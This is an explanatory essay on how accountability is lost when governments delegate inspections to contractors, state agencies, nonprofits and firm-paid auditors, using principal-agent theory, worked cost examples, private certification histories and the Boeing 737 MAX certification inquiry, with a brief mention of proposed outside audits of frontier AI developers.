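# Accountability gaps when governments delegate oversight to contractors and third-party auditors

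## What delegated oversight is and how accountability can be lost

Delegated oversight is when a public body responsible for checking an activity has someone else check it. A city may hire a company to inspect its care homes. A national environment agency may leave factory inspections to the states, and a food regulator may accept certificates from private inspectors paid by the farms they inspect. The public body is still legally responsible, so it is called the responsible agency, and whoever checks in its place is called the delegate.

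Governments have long used private firms for public work. In its early years, the United States government had them collect taxes and deliver mail, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Presidential Transition Memorandum No. 6* (2001). Since then, governments have increasingly delegated decisions that require judgement. *Supervising Outsourcing* (Mendelson, 2017) describes trade associations that draft safety standards which agencies then adopt as law, and private certifiers that decide whether a farm counts as organic. When a check of this kind fails, the inspector may have known of the danger but had no duty to explain the failure to the public, while the minister responsible for explaining it was unaware of the danger.

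### Delegating a service and delegating a check

Suppose a city pays a charity to run a homeless shelter. The city has delegated a service, and it can check what it paid for in several ways. Officials can count the beds and visit at supper time. The residents know whether the heating works and have good reason to complain if it doesn't.

Now suppose the city pays a second organisation to inspect the shelter. The city gets a report, and a report of "no violations" reads the same whether the inspector tried every fire door or never left the office. Residents seldom see the report. To learn whether the inspection was any good, the city must either send someone to inspect again (a backcheck) or wait for a fire to reveal what the inspector missed. Fires are rare, so a careless inspector can keep a clean record for years.

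In testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, Donald Kettl, a scholar of public administration, said that a "smart buyer" specifies clearly what it wants, chooses good suppliers, and keeps watching the quality (Kettl, 2016). He had commercially available services in mind. All three habits are harder to keep when a government is buying oversight. "Inspect the shelter properly" is a poor specification, because much of the work lies in judging cases that the rules did not foresee. A buyer can learn little from an inspector's past performance if the inspector's mistakes stay hidden. Watching the quality takes the same expertise that the city was trying to buy.

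Mendelson makes a similar distinction. In her account, food service for troops suits outsourcing because the government can describe the product in advance and let firms compete to supply it. A certifier of organic farms, by contrast, has to settle questions that the federal standard leaves open. The distinction is one of degree, because some checks, such as counting fire extinguishers, are easy to verify, while some services, such as psychiatric care, are hard for outsiders to judge.

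### Four kinds of delegate

Delegates differ in whom they have to please. The table shows the usual pattern for four types of delegate, though individual laws vary.

| Delegate | Who appoints it | Who pays it | Who receives its findings | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The responsible agency, by contract | The agency | The agency | The agency, by ending the contract |
| State agency | National law, or an agreement with the national agency | State taxpayers, often with a national grant | State officials first; the national agency through reports and reviews | Nobody outright; the national agency can withdraw approval or money and take the work back |
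| Nonprofit | The legislature or the agency, by statute, grant or formal recognition | Public grants, or fees from the industry it checks | The nonprofit's own board, and the agency so far as the law requires | The legislature or the agency, by withdrawing recognition or money |
| Auditor paid by the audited firm | The firm, often from an approved list | The firm | The firm; the agency may see only a certificate | The firm, by hiring another; the agency or an accreditor can only strike it off the list |

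Contractors can do sensitive work. Mendelson cites a case in which the government hired contractors to investigate alleged malfeasance by other federal contractors. Her example of a nonprofit is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve the board's rules. One programme can also delegate to more than one kind of body. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, accredits both private bodies and state governments to certify organic food.

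In the bottom row, the audited firm fills almost every role that the agency fills in the top row. This creates a pull toward leniency called the selection-and-payment conflict, which is the starting point for the theory of why a delegate may check badly. Ordinary labels tend to hide the difference between the two rows. A third-party auditor is an organisation, separate from both the regulated firm and the government, that checks the firm against a standard. But Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that some people call a consultant hired by the firm a "third party", while others would not count such a consultant as external at all. They recommend looking beyond the label at who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see and who reads the result.

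### The parts of accountability

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountability" often means little more than good government, and an observer can test whether a relationship meets it.

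The relationship has three parts. The actor must tell the forum what happened. It must also explain what happened, under questioning if the forum is not satisfied. Finally, it must stand to gain or lose by the forum's verdict. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, though the forum need not use it every time, and he includes informal consequences such as a ruined reputation. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office usually can't punish anyone, but it can expose waste to a parliament that puts pressure on the minister.

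Bovens describes parliamentary democracy as a chain in which voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, with each group accountable to the one that delegated to it. Delegated oversight adds one or more links after the civil servants. The extra links aggravate what he calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a result that an outsider cannot work out who should answer for it.

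Bovens's definition of accountability requires information about a failure, a duty to answer for it, and exposure to consequences. An accountability gap exists when no single actor has all three, even if different actors in the chain each have some of them.

### A factory and its inspector

An invented case shows how accountability can be lost. A legislature passes a law that limits solvent fumes in factories and tells the labour agency to have every factory inspected each year. The agency has twelve inspectors for three thousand factories, so it writes a rule that lets a factory hire any inspection firm on an approved list and send the agency a certificate. A paint factory hires such a firm. The firm's inspector notices that an extraction fan has stopped working, mentions it to the manager, accepts a promise to repair it and issues the certificate. The full report stays with the factory.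 Nobody repairs the fan, and a year later eleven workers fall ill.

The factory will have to answer for the fan. It is much less clear who answers for the inspection.

The first thing lost is information. The inspector knew about the fan, but the agency knew only that a certificate had arrived. In its annual report, the agency told the legislature that 97 per cent of factories held certificates, which was true but gave no information about fans. The workers might have asked to see the inspection report, but the firm is a private company, and Mendelson notes that the US Freedom of Information Act does not apply when a private entity is the actor. She gives a real example of similar missing information. In September 2015, federal health agencies traced a salmonella outbreak to cucumbers from Mexico, but even then research could not establish whether accredited private inspectors had ever looked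 at the cucumbers or the facility that supplied them.

The duty to explain is lost next. A legislative committee questions the head of the agency, who replies that her staff relied on an approved firm. The firm says that its contract was with the factory and that it followed the checklist in the agency's own rule. The factory manager has a valid certificate. All of them may be telling the truth. Bovens describes a standard remedy for the problem of many hands: hold the person at the top responsible and let that person question subordinates down the chain of command. Here the chain of command ends at the agency, because the inspector works for someone else.

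The last part of accountability to fail is the agency's ability to impose consequences. The agency can strike the inspection firm off its list, but if that firm covers four hundred factories, they are left without an inspector and the agency still has only twelve staff. Delegates can also acquire political protection. The National Academy of Public Administration warned that contractors, through their supporters in Congress, become a force for continuing the programmes they work on. Mendelson found that by mid-2015 the Department of Agriculture had revoked the accreditation of only two domestic organic certifiers, in a programme with nearly eighty accredited organisations. She rightly treats that number with caution, since it would also be low if the certifiers were good at their work.

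Restoring one part of accountability does not close the gap. If the agency published every inspection report online, the information would be available, but nobody in particular would have to read it or question the firm. Bovens makes this point about transparency in general, which can inform a forum but does not by itself create one.

Direct inspection can also fail. One of the agency's own twelve inspectors could have accepted the same promise from the same manager. But the agency would then have held the notes, and a supervisor could have questioned and disciplined the inspector.

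Delegation can also add accountability. In 2000, the legal scholar Jody Freeman criticised administrative lawyers for treating private actors almost entirely as a threat and argued that private actors can also be a regulatory resource. The invented case partly supports her argument. If the rule had required the inspection firm to send its full report to the agency and answer the agency's questions, officials would have learned far more about three thousand factories than twelve inspectors could find out.

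### Why governments delegate

Officials most readily cite expertise as their reason for delegating oversight. When Congress set up the organic food programme in 1990, the Senate report explained that the Department of Agriculture would rely on existing certifiers, who had the knowledge and staff. Delegating also saves time, since an agency can start using an existing network immediately. It can save public money too, especially where the audited firm pays the auditor and the agency needs no contract. In Government Executive's *Can Public Policy Survive Without Government?* (2015), Brinton Milward, who studies contracting in mental health, describes the hope that private and nonprofit organisations will work "better, faster and cheaper" than slow bureaucracies.

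Limits on staff matter at least as much. In Governing's *The Silent Revolution*, Paul Posner, who directed the public administration programme at George Mason University, noted that federal spending rose from 11.6 per cent of the US economy in 1948 to 20.1 per cent in 2005, while the number of federal civilian employees hardly changed. There were between 1.6 and 2 million under President Truman and about 1.8 million under President George W. Bush. Contractors, nonprofits, states and cities did the additional work.

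A less comfortable reason for delegating oversight is distance from politics, which can protect decisions from party pressure but also protect officials from blame. Michaels argues in *Privatization's Pretensions* that the usual debate over efficiency and accountability misses some of the ways policymakers use outsourcing, and Mendelson cites him for the claim that agencies sometimes use private bodies to avoid the legal duties that bind government. Officials can also keep the credit for work that others do. Farms sell food under a "USDA Organic" label although the department does not inspect them, and Mendelson had to search through its website to find any mention of the certifiers.

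Lester Salamon (2001), in *The New Governance and the Tools of Public Action*, calls the result of these choices "third-party government", a system in which outsiders share public authority and exercise much of the discretion over how to use it. His extreme example is publicly funded mental health care in Tucson. Arizona signed a master contract with a nonprofit, which in turn contracted with more than twenty other agencies, and no state or federal official ever met a patient.

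Salamon estimated that goods and services provided directly by federal employees made up about 5 per cent of federal activity in fiscal year 1999. Adding income support, interest payments and direct loans brought the government's direct share to 28 per cent. The estimate counts tax breaks and deposit insurance alongside ordinary spending, so it indicates scale rather than a share of the budget. It also covers mostly services and money, and inspection is a small part at best.

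Delegated government is also called the "hollow state". *Governing the Hollow State* (Milward and Provan, 2000) uses the term as a metaphor for the growing reliance on third parties, often nonprofits, to deliver social services and act in the state's name. *The increasingly hollow state* (Milward, 2014) measures hollowness by the number of steps between the source of the taxpayers' money and its use. Milward thinks hollow arrangements can succeed, and his research found that they performed reasonably well when they were stable, government dealt with a reasonably centralised lead contractor, and funding matched the number of clients. Those findings come from health and human services, where clients can notice bad treatment, and it's uncertain how far they apply to inspection.

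In *Sharing Power*, Kettl found that government had largely been a poor judge of the markets it bought from, and that the problems grew as competition weakened. Mendelson adds that government can gradually lose its ability to judge. The federal agency for pipeline safety had relied for decades on private technical standards, including a code for boilers and pressure vessels. When Congress required free online access to all such standards, the engineering society that wrote the code would not agree. The agency had neither the expertise nor the money to write a replacement, and Mendelson doubts that it could have reviewed the code competently in the first place.

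All these authors agree that the government remains responsible after it has handed over the work. *Holding "Governance" Accountable* argues that accountability still belongs to the government because the government directs and pays for the service. This reasoning fits contractors well, but it fits poorly when the audited firm chooses and pays its own auditor, because the government then neither directs nor pays for the audit.

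The question now arises for artificial intelligence because legislators want outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and have few technical staff of their own to do them. In 2022, Raji and colleagues judged that US regulators lacked the capacity to audit algorithms themselves. A bill before Congress that year would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new posts to reduce the shortage. Raji and colleagues also cited cases in which public bodies missed problems. For example, the federal standards institute regularly tested face-recognition products for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups, until an outside audit drew attention to the problem. But they did not expect audits alone to make developers accountable, and they emphasized the terms under which the auditor works.

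## Theory: why a delegate may check badly

Economists treat delegation as a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a factory owner, depends on an agent whose effort the owner cannot watch, so the owner looks for a way of paying that gives the agent a reason to work well. A labour agency that inspects factories with its own staff already has a version of this problem, because it cannot watch every factory all year. If it delegates the inspections, it has the problem twice, because it also cannot see how hard the inspector looked.

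### Two layers of hidden behaviour

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985) gave an early model of the two-layer problem, with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. Only the agent produces anything. The supervisor observes something about the agent's effort and reports it to the principal, who cannot verify the report. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, a production engineer tests a sample, and the principal sees only that the parts have arrived.

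If the principal can see every payment among the three, it can simply pay the engineer the same amount whatever the report. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the principal learns everything the engineer knows. This can fail when the worker can reward the engineer in secret. If the principal cuts the worker's pay for each reported fault, both gain when the engineer reports fewer faults and they share the money saved. In Tirole's example, the principal then learns nothing and might as well not hire an engineer. The secret rewards need not be money, and Tirole expected that most would not be. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French state organisations usually sided with their employees and told their superiors little about what went on in their shops.

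This result holds only if the principal has no other evidence. If the principal later observes something related to quality, such as customers returning faulty parts, the engineer's pay can depend on it, and supervision becomes useful again. In delegated oversight, such evidence usually comes from a backcheck or an accident.

The audited firm can reward a lenient third-party auditor openly and legally with another contract, and the auditor knows that a harsh report puts that contract at risk.

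Tirole took the supervisor's effort as given, so his engineer always tests the sample and can only misreport the result. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added the possibility that the agent pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. They found that the principal can ignore this second kind of collusion when monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. Thorough inspection of a complicated plant is seldom cheap, so an agency often can't count on that condition.

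### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, an inspection firm finds a serious defect in a factory that is worth $1 million to the firm in future fees. Reporting the defect raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, an expected cost of $400,000. A false pass has a 2 per cent chance of being discovered, which would cost the firm $5 million, so its expected cost is $100,000. The firm can therefore expect to be $300,000 better off if it passes the factory.

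If a false pass is discovered 10 per cent of the time, its expected cost rises to $500,000, and the strict report is cheaper by $100,000. The break-even discovery rate is 8 per cent.

If the agency picks next year's inspector by lot, a strict report no longer affects the inspection firm's chance of future work. The cost of strictness falls from $400,000 to zero, and the firm earns more by reporting honestly even when only 2 per cent of false passes come to light. After reviewing the measured effects of how auditors are paid and chosen, Raji and colleagues concluded that audited firms should ideally neither select nor directly pay their auditors.

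So far we have assumed that the inspection firm already knows about the defect, but it must first decide how hard to look. Suppose that one factory in five has a serious defect. A thorough inspection always finds the defect and costs $30,000 more than a quick one, which never finds it. The firm passes every factory it inspects quickly. If a thorough inspection finds a defect, the firm reports or hides it, whichever is cheaper.

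| Who picks the inspection firm | False passes that come to light | Expected cost of a thorough inspection | Expected cost of a quick one | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The factory | 2% | $50,000 | $20,000 | Quick |
| The factory | 10% | $110,000 | $100,000 | Quick |
| A lot | 2% | $30,000 | $20,000 | Quick |
| A lot | 10% | $30,000 | $100,000 | Thorough |

Either reform alone gives the inspection firm enough reason to report a defect it has found but, with these numbers, not enough to look for one. An inspector who expects to have to report defects, and to lose a client for doing so, has a reason not to find them. When the factory chooses the inspector and the discovery rate is 10 per cent, the quick inspection is only slightly cheaper, and at 12 per cent the thorough one is cheaper. The example also assumes equal penalties for carelessness and lying. If courts and agencies punish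 carelessness less severely, the quick inspection becomes more attractive.

McAllister (2012) describes quick audits in *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*. Auditors who work for a set fee tend to keep their own costs down, and she cites a scholar who found that auditors spent about a day at each Asian garment factory, including only 30 to 45 minutes on the factory floor.

No one in the example has to be dishonest. McAllister also draws on research on accountants suggesting that bias can be unconscious. Ambiguous standards leave room for interpretation, auditors come to equate the client's interests with their own, and they are more willing to harm investors they don't know than a client they do.

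### When the harm is rare and comes late

Without a backcheck, a false pass is discovered only if someone traces an accident to it. In the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Food inspectors didn't stop outbreaks* (2009), the food-safety consultant Robert LaBudde says that companies get into trouble only when the media trace a problem back to them, which he calls "rare, like a meteor strike".

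Delay weakens the incentive further. If the inspection firm discounts future losses at 8 per cent a year, a $5 million loss fifteen years after the audit is equivalent to about $1.6 million today. At the earlier discovery rate of 10 per cent, the expected cost of a false pass drops from $500,000 to about $158,000, and leniency is again cheaper than a strict report. The person who signs the certificate may discount the loss much more steeply, because they could have retired by then.

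If only one false pass in two hundred is discovered, the penalty must exceed $80 million to outweigh the $400,000 cost of a strict report. An inspection firm with assets of $5 million can't pay that, and raising the penalty beyond what the firm owns adds little deterrence unless the firm must carry insurance and the insurer monitors it closely.

Even an inspection firm with hundreds of clients can keep a clean record by luck. Suppose a careless firm has 400 client factories, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident each year. Its clients will have no serious accidents in about 67 per cent of years. If a careful competitor with the same number of clients halves the risk, its clients will have none in about 82 per cent of years. After three or four years, an agency that looks only at accident records could easily rank the careless firm above the careful one.

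### Six failure modes

Incentives explain only some bad checks. An honest inspector with plenty of time can still look at the wrong thing, or send a good report to an agency that doesn't understand it. The six failure modes below cover both kinds of problem.

1. *Selection-and-payment conflict.* The audited firm chooses and pays the auditor, so strictness costs the auditor money. McAllister calls this having two masters: the client wants its data approved, while the agency wants someone to search the data for errors. Selling other services to the same client makes the conflict worse. If the factory in the example also bought $2 million of consulting, a strict report would put $3 million at risk and its expected cost would triple. The conflict also affects price. *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (2014) describes suppliers who must have a certificate and want the cheapest one available,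 which gives auditors a reason to reduce rigour. In 2009, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists, some food audits cost as little as $1,000, while the US Food and Drug Administration spent $8,000 to inspect a plant.

2. *A scope or standard that misses the real hazard.* The auditor checks what the standard lists, and the danger lies elsewhere. Checklists make audits uniform but can ignore what is peculiar to one plant. Auditors also turn to things that are easy to observe, and McAllister cites Australian compliance audits that relied mainly on management documents and interviews with senior managers. ISO 14001, a widely used standard for environmental management, sets no level of environmental performance, so a firm can follow it faithfully and still pollute. Better incentives do nothing about this, since even a perfectly diligent auditor would check the same list.

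3. *Too little access.* The firm controls the doors, the records and the staff, and the auditor sees what the firm shows. Raji and colleagues cite a study of factory monitoring by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which missed major violations partly because managers screened information and interviews beforehand. Advance notice can have a similar effect. In another study they cite, of 205 English hospitals, patients rated the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods.

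4. *Loss of the agency's own expertise.* Officials learn how a rule works by applying it. When someone else applies it, they stop learning, and after some years they may be unable to tell a good report from a bad one or to notice that the rule needs changing. The money saved appears in the first budget and the lost skill much later. Massachusetts expected to need 519 staff to run a programme for cleaning up hazardous waste without private professionals, and 324 with them. By 2005 it had 165. McAllister cites this as evidence of savings, which it is, but those figures can't show whether 165 people were enough to supervise the professionals.

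5. *A delegate that the agency cannot replace.* A threat of dismissal works only if someone else can take over. Suppose that $4 million of the $5 million penalty in the example comes from losing accreditation, and everybody knows that the agency will never withdraw it. The real penalty is then $1 million, and even a 10 per cent discovery rate makes a false pass cost only $100,000. McAllister argues that an agency can remove a bad verifier (her term for a private auditor who checks legal compliance) much more easily than it can dismiss a bad civil servant. That is plausible where many verifiers compete, and doubtful where one or two do most of the work.

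6. *Responsibility split so that each party relies on another.* The agency trusts the certificate, the inspector trusts the factory's maintenance log, and the factory manager treats the inspection as the safety check. Each of them saves money by assuming that another has looked. Two independent inspectors who each catch 90 per cent of defects will together miss 1 per cent. If each relaxes because the other exists, and catches only half, they will together miss 25 per cent, which is worse than one careful inspector working alone.

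These failures can reinforce one another. Raji and colleagues warn that an audit may be no different in practice from the firm checking itself when the firm chooses and pays the auditor, decides the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

### The case for private checking

Private checkers have sometimes done much better than the arithmetic above implies, and better than the governments they worked alongside. Lytton (2014) argues this in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, using two American examples, fire safety and kosher food.

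Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in the 1890s, when fire insurers paid an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to test building materials and electrical appliances. City governments had struggled to regulate fire risk because they lacked expertise and faced opposition from developers. From 1916 UL was funded entirely by fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested, a clear case of the selection-and-payment conflict. Yet the historians and political scientists whom Lytton cites judge that UL helped reduce fire risk and that its certification was highly reliable. UL charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed. In larger regions it moved inspectors between routes to keep them from growing careless, and it submitted test results to outside councils for approval.

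Manufacturers' payments to UL did less harm than one would expect because insurers paid for fire losses, investigated the causes and required UL-approved materials as a condition of coverage. A label that insurers distrusted would have been worth little to manufacturers, so they had a reason to want a strict tester.

Fraud was once widespread in kosher food. New York City's Department of Markets estimated in 1925 that 40 per cent of the meat sold there as kosher was not. By the late 1930s the city and the state together had sixteen inspectors for 18,000 establishments. Private certification agencies, led by the Orthodox Union, later took over much of the work. The Orthodox Union's inspectors received fixed salaries whether or not a product passed. Between 2005 and 2010, New York State made more than 3,700 inspections of industrial kosher plants and found four violations of its kosher fraud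 law.

Certification doesn't deserve all the credit for that impressive record. Lytton points out that packaged food spreads the cost of supervision over many thousands of items, so a manufacturer saves far less by cheating than a butcher did. He also acknowledges that neither field has an objective benchmark for the quality of its standards, and that two examples can't justify a general preference for private checking.

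### What reputation needs

The worked example shows why reputation can matter so much. If the inspection firm has forty other clients, each worth $1 million, and news of a false pass drives half of them away, the loss on discovery rises from $5 million to $25 million. Even at a 2 per cent discovery rate, a false pass then has an expected cost of $500,000, and the strict report is cheaper.

Concern for reputation keeps an inspector strict only if its other clients want a strict inspector. A firm that needs a certificate only to satisfy the law may not mind that its inspector once passed a bad factory, and may even prefer a lenient one. *Intermediaries revisited* disputes the usual claim in law and economics that concern for reputation makes established certifiers nearly infallible, and observes that the gap between that theory and practice is widest in financial markets.

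Lytton identifies five market conditions behind the successes he describes. Consumers must want certification enough for manufacturers to pay for it. Certifiers must compete on how reliable their brands are. They must also depend on one another, as when an agency that certifies ice cream has to trust whoever certified the vanilla. A few large certifiers should hold most of the market, so that they can agree on standards and enforce them. Finally, some users must be vigilant enough to catch mistakes. Observant Jews, who make up 8 per cent of kosher consumers, read labels closely and telephone the agencies about errors. Insurers had a similar role in fire safety.

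Many government checks lack these conditions. Workers who breathe solvent fumes do not buy the paint, and people who live below a dam do not choose who inspects it. They may care a great deal about a good inspection, but they cannot reward an honest inspector with their business. Lytton's condition that a few certifiers dominate the market also has a drawback. A few dominant certifiers can coordinate standards more easily, but the government will find it harder to do without any one of them.

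Professional norms can support reputation or partly replace it. UL's engineers accepted lower pay than comparable work offered elsewhere, and some fire-safety professionals called themselves "anti-combustion missionaries". For a kosher inspector, causing another Jew to eat forbidden food is a serious sin. Such commitments give people a reason to check carefully even when nobody would notice a lapse. These commitments need a community that shares the purpose and can recognize good work, and a new auditing trade may take decades to develop one.

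Legal liability makes a false pass more expensive for the auditor and gives victims a reason to investigate. *Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence* proposes liability to offset the payment conflict. For liability to deter, courts must allow claims by people who never hired the auditor, victims must be able to trace their injury to a bad audit, and the auditor must have enough money or insurance to pay.

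### What licensed competition needs

McAllister's argument depends much less on consumers, because in her scheme the law creates the demand for verification and the government regulates the verifiers. She compares private verification with the limited public checking that actually exists, and a private verifier with imperfect incentives may well improve on that. In 2006, for example, the Food and Drug Administration inspected 115,000 of 9.1 million imported food shipments. She also points to the federal register of toxic releases, where polluters estimate their own figures and usually nobody verifies them. A 2004 study by environmental groups suggested that the register understated releases by about 15 per cent.

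She sets demanding conditions. The government or a body it approves must accredit verifiers, and rules should require rotation and restrict side consulting. Tirole's model supports rotation because long relationships make secret bargains easier to keep, although a new auditor has to learn the plant from the beginning. Verifiers must give the agency a substantial report instead of a yes or no. The agency must also inspect the verifiers, accompany them on visits and recheck some of the firms itself.

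McAllister concedes that the staff shortages which lead governments to delegate will also limit their supervision of verifiers. She replies that an agency can watch a few verifiers more easily than many firms. The earlier invented case, with twelve government inspectors and three thousand factories, shows how this could work. If each inspector made thirty backchecks a year, together they would cover 360 factories, or 12 per cent. In the worked example, a 12 per cent discovery rate was enough to make both honest reporting and thorough inspection worthwhile, even when the factory chose its inspector. The same twelve people inspecting on their own would leave 88 per cent of factories unchecked. This result holds only if backchecks are random, they find what the first inspector missed, and the agency imposes the $5 million loss.

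Private verification might still cost more in total than public inspection. California's air regulator estimated that verifying greenhouse gas reports would cost $2,000 to $8,000 a year for small facilities and $10,000 to $40,000 for large ones. McAllister thinks better information and compliance could justify the expense.

Competition among licensed verifiers can raise or lower quality. Verifiers compete on credibility when their clients need a certificate that others will believe, but on price and ease when any certificate will do. Licensing can exclude the worst verifiers only if the agency can recognise bad work and has other verifiers ready to take over. Proposals for regulatory markets in AI also assume that both conditions hold.

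## Disaster inquiries: what went wrong in four delegated checks

After a disaster, investigators can often obtain the emails, test results and calculations behind an approval. They can then establish what the delegate knew when it approved the product or structure that failed, which an agency seldom learns in normal times. The four cases here concern an aircraft, melons, breast implants and a dam. In the first three, the delegates could argue that no rule required them to do more. At the dam, the engineers signed off even though their own calculations had shown the danger.

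### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an American-made aircraft before anyone can sell or fly it in the United States. It has used delegates for more than fifty years. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a system created in 2005, a manufacturer's own employees check designs against federal rules on the agency's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorised representatives when it developed the 737 MAX. They depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotion, whereas a third-party auditor usually has other clients.

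The fullest account of what followed is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The committee report's conclusions are harsh, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's and the FAA's own records.

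Before 2005, the FAA appointed representatives individually, and each dealt regularly with a named FAA contact. Under ODA, Boeing appointed and managed them, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. This spared the specialists many enquiries, but it also meant that a representative with a concern would normally take it to the company first. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of aviation authorities, found that the arrangement prevented representatives from raising concerns freely with the FAA.

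The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The review team counted 24 engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, only six of them senior.

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Two sensors measured the angle at which the wings met the air, but MCAS used only one. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than twenty times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a false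 reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

### What the representatives knew

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing confirmed that it had no record of sharing the documents and said no rule required it to share them.

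In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. According to the meeting notes, presenting it as new could bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing's lawyer told the committee in 2020 that the participants had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS. The committee's staff pointed out that, under the plan in those notes, Boeing would use that name only internally.

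Some representatives noticed the danger. In 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty readings and about MCAS activating repeatedly, both of which later contributed to the two crashes. Colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted the concerns. Boeing found no real violation of its requirements, made minor adjustments and did not tell the FAA.

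Boeing could say that it had no duty to report in these three episodes. It had a weaker defence over a warning meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing complained to its supplier that the warning did not work on most MAX aircraft, and a representative accepted a plan to leave the repair until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. Nobody classed the warning as critical to safety, but it was part of the design the FAA had approved, so it had to work on every aircraft.

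Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told committee staff that they knew of the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant issue. The survey shows that pressure was common, but it can't show that pressure silenced any particular representative. A narrow reading of the rules would also explain most of the cases in which representatives stayed silent.

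### What the FAA knew

In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could move the aircraft's tail surface further at low speed. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA group that gave permission did not know about the redesign. The office that oversaw Boeing didn't know either, because it had delegated the work on MCAS and Boeing had not updated the plans.

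FAA test pilots in Seattle knew about the MCAS redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the other two offices. Delegation can therefore only partly explain the agency's ignorance. The review team nevertheless concluded that FAA technical staff with full details of MCAS would probably have seen that it could overpower other flight controls.

The FAA's conduct after the first crash had even less to do with delegation. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, saying it lacked the data to justify grounding them. It grounded them three days after the second crash. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other matters, including the 787's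 lightning protection. Public employees would have faced the same industry pressure even if they had run the whole certification process.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. If so, the rules were a large part of the problem, because they allowed a delegate who knew of a catastrophic test result to keep it inside the company. The case combines a standard that did not cover the hazard with an extreme selection-and-payment conflict, since the delegate was a Boeing employee.

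Responsibility also appears to have been split. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, could activate repeatedly or had produced the bad simulator result. He said he had relied on the engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

Delegation may have weakened the FAA's own expertise. The review team thought that FAA engineers might have lacked the technical insight to judge compliance because they had been too little involved. Replacing the delegate would also have been hard, since 24 engineers could not quickly have taken over the work of 1,500 representatives. Removing even one bad delegate could be slow. In an older case, the FAA refused to renew a person's appointment more than three years after its first concerns. The representatives could see the test results and emails that mattered, so poor access was not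 their problem.

### Reforming the delegation system

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act required the FAA to approve individual representatives, allowed penalties for managers who interfere with them, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It also ordered an expert panel to examine how delegation was working.

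The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted seven surveys, according to The Air Current. In February 2024, it described a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers, and said employees who checked aircraft doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation (Koenig, 2024). Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives, which reduced the opportunities for interference. But it still decided their pay and furlough ranking, and the panel warned that both left room for retaliation, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). The law had made it riskier for managers to punish a representative openly, but a small pay rise is much harder to recognise as punishment.

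The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing and seven for the FAA alone, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

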